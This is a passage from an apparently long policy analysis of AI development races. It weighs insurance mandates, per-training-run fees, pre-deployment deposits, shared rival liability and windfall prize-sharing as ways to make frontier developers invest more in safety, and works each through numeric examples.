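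The premium also depends on the insurer's view of the risk, not the developer's. Suppose the insurer puts the chance of catastrophe at 4 percent and an overconfident developer puts it at 0.1 percent. Then $100 billion of cover would cost at least $4 billion, even though the developer would consider $100 million a fair price.

That is still not enough to change the decision in the testing example. With $100 billion of cover, the extra month would save the developer $2 billion in premiums and $4.7 billion in its own expected losses. The developer would prefer to test only if the cover reached about $613 billion, far more than insurers could provide. Compulsory insurance would therefore affect a race mainly by giving insurers a veto. A rule requiring $100 billion of cover when nobody sold it would amount to a ban, except for companies rich enough to insure themselves.

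The main precedent is nuclear power. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited the liability of nuclear operators and made them buy insurance up to the limit, leaving the public to bear any larger losses. Nuclear liability is also strict, so operators are liable even when they are not at fault, and exclusive, so only the operator is liable. Trout wants similar rules for frontier developers whenever an AI system causes a catastrophic loss or easily could have.

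Nuclear insurers also act as inspectors. American Nuclear Insurers, an insurance pool with a monopoly on covering harm to outsiders, sends specialist engineers into plants and shares their recommendations with its policyholders. The utilities are also insured by a mutual that they own, which requires them to join an industry body that runs its own inspections. When one utility ignored that body's warnings, the body sent them to the company's board and the nuclear regulator, and the utility's two top executives were dismissed as a result.

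Trout gives reasons to expect similar behaviour in AI. Insurers cannot price very rare disasters from past claims, so they have to study how such disasters could happen. If they pool their money to offer cover, none of them has to worry that competitors will benefit from its safety research. And if cover is compulsory, customers cannot leave when the insurer makes demands.

In other industries, insurers have underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged policyholders to comply superficially or hide information. Trout therefore favours a narrow insurance requirement, limited to a few major developers and to the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. He prefers a mutual and would ban pure captives, insurers owned by the company they insure. A captive provides no independent assessment of the risk and little outside money. A mutual owned by rivals has a different weakness in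 a race, because its members could impose harsh terms on whichever of them was about to take the lead.

Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He argues that developers or their insurers should therefore bear even the largest risks. Trout argues that a legal cap would still increase the amount available to victims if it were well above a company's assets and backed by insurance.

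### A government fee for each training run

Where no private insurer will take the risk, the government could charge for it. Trout proposes a compulsory scheme in which a developer pays a fee each time it trains a model using more than a certain amount of computing power. In return, the government covers claims from disasters too large for insurers. American nuclear operators paid similar fees, but the government based them only on a plant's maximum power output, so running a plant more safely did not lower its fee.

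To set better prices, an agency would survey independent experts and the developers about the chances of various disasters. It would pay respondents more for answers that turned out to be more common than other respondents had predicted. Under this method, called the Bayesian Truth Serum, anyone who expects most others to answer honestly can expect to earn the most by doing the same. Developers would still want to understate their own risks, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Its rivals might then exaggerate its risks, which is one reason he wants independent experts to make up the vast majority of respondents.

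In principle, such a fee could do more than any insurance policy now on sale. The developer would pay it even if no near miss ever happened and no court survived the catastrophe. If the fee equalled the expected harm, the extra month in the testing example would cut it from $40 billion to $20 billion, saving the developer more than the $17 billion the month costs. Trout's version would not quite provide this incentive to test, because the agency charges the fee on the training run and fixes the scale of fees between surveys, perhaps for a year. A developer with a finished model has already paid, so the fee gives it no reason to test for another month. To change that, the agency would have to charge again at release or give a refund for testing. But a fee on training would cover models that a developer uses only in-house, which product liability does not.

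Weil points out that a jury in a near-miss case would know more than anyone estimating the risk before release, because it would have seen how the system failed. A fee has to be set using poorer information, but it can be charged before an accident happens.

Trout would spend the money on safety research, with government grants that grow as more developers contribute to a project. Under the usual formula, the government would raise four $1 million contributions from different developers to a total of $16 million, but would add nothing to a $4 million contribution from one developer. Cheaper safety would help every developer, although labs in Gan's model respond to better safety research partly by racing faster.

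### Deposits before deployment

Tan proposes a deposit that a developer would forfeit by deploying without an independent safety certificate. This would give even a developer that was sure its system was safe a reason to wait for the certificate.

How long a developer would wait depends on how much money it can lock up. If revenue covered its other costs, Anthropic could deposit about $167 billion, which is its $237 billion less the $69.8 billion it has committed to pay within a year. If each month of delay cost it $17 billion, it would wait almost ten months rather than forfeit a deposit of that size. In a pure winner-take-all race, where a month of delay costs $77 billion, it would wait about two months. A developer also can't spend locked-up money on chips, so the deposit would slow it down even if it never forfeited the money, and would slow a startup far more than Alphabet.

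The certifier would in effect decide how long the race paused. Tan compares the deposit to cyber catastrophe bonds, which pay out when an incident reaches measurable limits, but AI evaluators have no comparably simple measure of a system's safety. A certifier that developers choose and pay has a reason to be lenient. A government agency might be stricter, but it could come under pressure to favour a national champion. The rule would also need to define deployment so that a developer could not avoid it by using a dangerous system in-house.

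Tan suggests that developers could use catastrophe bonds instead of escrow accounts. In an ordinary catastrophe bond, outside investors put up the money and lose it if the specified event occurs. If a developer raised its deposit this way, its main expense would be the interest it paid those investors, so the bond would deter it less than a deposit of its own cash.

### Making rivals pay the excess

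Friedman would make all frontier developers responsible for what a bankrupt rival cannot pay. If one of four developers had $200 billion and caused a $500 billion disaster, it would pay everything it had, and the other three would share the remaining $300 billion. He models this on the funds American insurers use to cover a failed competitor's claims. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, a shorter version of his argument, suggests setting each firm's share by a formula, much as the US government does when it charges banks for deposit insurance. The formula would use factors such as computing power and AI revenue, which measure a firm's size better than how careful it is.

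With equal shares, each rival in the example would lose $100 billion if the first developer caused a disaster. Friedman expects developers to monitor one another, agree on safety practices and share tools for controlling AI systems. A tool that cut the first developer's chance of disaster by one percentage point would save each rival an expected $1 billion. But if sharing the tool lowered a rival's own chance of winning a $1 trillion prize by more than 0.1 percentage points, that rival would be better off not sharing it.

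Free riding is another obstacle. Suppose an audit of the first developer would cost $1.2 billion and reduce its risk by the same one point. The rivals would save $3 billion together but only $1 billion each, so none would pay for the audit alone. They could share the cost through a joint inspection body like the nuclear industry's. But that body would also learn how close each developer was to finishing, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model such knowledge often makes a race more dangerous.

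Friedman proposes an antitrust exemption so that developers can agree on safety measures without breaking competition law. Developers might also use these discussions to fix prices or to set audit requirements that newcomers could not afford. An agreement to slow down would also restrict competition, but in a dangerous race that could be its main benefit. An exemption would have to distinguish delays for testing from delays that only protect profits.

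Shared liability could also make the race more reckless, because coming second would no longer protect a developer from the winner's mistakes. In the simple race between level rivals, if a disaster destroys the prize and the winner must pay damages equal to it, both developers cut safety to 0.5. If the loser also had to pay half as much, they would cut it to 0.33. Tan's shared catastrophe has a similar effect. For the scheme to be worthwhile as a deterrent, monitoring and shared tools would have to reduce risk by more than this extra recklessness adds, although victims would collect more money either way.

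Friedman worries more about moral hazard, since a developer may take less care if others will pay. He would limit this by making the responsible firm pay everything it can first. But he also sees a danger in bankrupting a developer, because its staff and models might go to less scrupulous firms or foreign competitors. Its rivals could instead pay earlier and treat the money as a loan.

### Sharing the prize

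Bova and colleagues extend Armstrong and colleagues' race model with a windfall clause, under which the winner donates part of its profits. The donation narrows the gap between the payoffs of winning and losing, so a follower has less reason to overtake and the leader can be safer.

Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so without a clause it chooses a safety of 0.4. Suppose both developers value a donated dollar at 60 cents. If they pledge about 71 percent of the prize, the leader can choose total safety and still win. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.71, because it gains more from avoiding disaster than it loses by donating, and the follower's rises from 0.2 to 0.57. When developers know their positions, the leader's best pledge is the smallest one that gives total safety, as long as they do not dislike the donations too much.

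Developers can also gain by signing the clause before they know who is ahead. In the two-team race with a 23 percent chance of disaster, both teams would gain from pledging the whole prize if they valued a donated dollar at 60 cents or more. Bova and colleagues find that a more dangerous race makes developers more willing to sign. The clause takes effect only if every competitor joins, so no developer risks giving up its prize while its rivals keep theirs.

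Before anyone had won the race, developers who learned their positions would still prefer the original clause to having none. But a winner beyond the reach of the courts would be better off keeping the money. Rivals could exchange shares now instead of promising money later, but such a winner might ignore its shareholders too.

Tan calculates how much the follower would have to receive for rivals to deploy only when deployment is worthwhile for the two of them together. The critical share is

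S* = (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D),

where π is the chance that the system is safe, D is each player's loss in a catastrophe and I is the cost of deployment. The table uses the earlier values, I = 1 and π = 0.9, and compares the share with the private liability that would have the same effect.

| Each player's loss, D | Follower's share, S* | Equivalent private liability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33.3% | 20 |
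| 100 | 47.6% | 200 |
| 300 | 49.2% | 600 |

The required liability grows in proportion to the size of the catastrophe, but the follower never needs more than half the prize. That share has to be set precisely, though. When D = 100, rivals should deploy once AGI is worth 23.3. They deploy at 11.1 if the follower gets 45 percent, but wait until 55.6 if it gets 49 percent. At exactly half, neither would pay to deploy even a safe system, since each could collect as much by letting the other deploy. Tan would rather set the share too high than too low, because society can recover from a delay but not from an existential catastrophe.

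He also recommends combining prize sharing with monitoring of each developer's progress. A leader that knows its rivals are far behind can take its time. Near the end of the race, though, a developer that learns through monitoring that it is about to lose might respond by deploying an unsafe system. A guaranteed share of the prize would weaken that temptation.

### Smaller prizes or larger penalties

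Combining the two approaches in the simple race shows how much each can do. Suppose two level rivals know their positions and a disaster destroys the prize. The winner pays damages of L after a disaster, and if its system works it gives the loser a share S of the prize. The rivals then stop cutting safety at

L/(1 − 2S + L).

| Damages, as a multiple of the prize | Winner keeps everything | Loser gets 25% | Loser gets 45% |
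|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

Giving the loser a quarter of the prize has the same effect on safety as doubling the damages. This matters because a developer cannot pay more in damages than its assets are worth, but its assets do not limit the loser's share of the prize. If those assets are worth a tenth of the prize, liability alone can raise safety to only 0.09. Safety can reach 0.5 if the loser also gets 45 percent of the prize.

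When developers are evenly matched and the winner pays no damages for a disaster, sharing the prize does not make them safer unless they split it equally. The winner loses only the prize if a disaster happens, so each developer still cuts safety to zero to get the larger share. Sharing does help when one developer has a clear lead, as the windfall example shows, because any narrowing of the gap between the shares lets the leader use more of its lead for safety.

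### When a foreign rival stays out

Near-miss damages, like ordinary ones, are hard to collect from a developer with no American assets. The United States could require insurance, deposits or fees from any company selling in its market, but a foreign company that expected to win the race without American revenue could avoid them by not selling there. Under shared residual liability, a foreign developer outside the scheme would pay nothing towards the damages from an American rival's disaster.

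Bova and colleagues' windfall clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a foreign rival could block it by refusing. A domestic version could take effect once all American developers had joined, and in the simple race it would work better than damages against a foreign rival. In the earlier case, the American leader is 0.05 ahead of its American rival and 0.10 ahead of a foreign one, and liability lets the foreign developer win. If the two American firms instead agree to split the prize equally, the second has no reason to overtake the first, so the leader can raise its safety from 0.05 to 0.10 and still win. If the foreign developer is 0.30 behind, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.30, compared with 0.25 under liability.

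Splitting the prize makes the two American firms nearly a single team, so they would need permission from competition authorities. It also leaves the threat from the foreign rival unchanged. If that rival is almost level, the leader cannot slow down without risking its lead, whatever it has agreed with other American firms.
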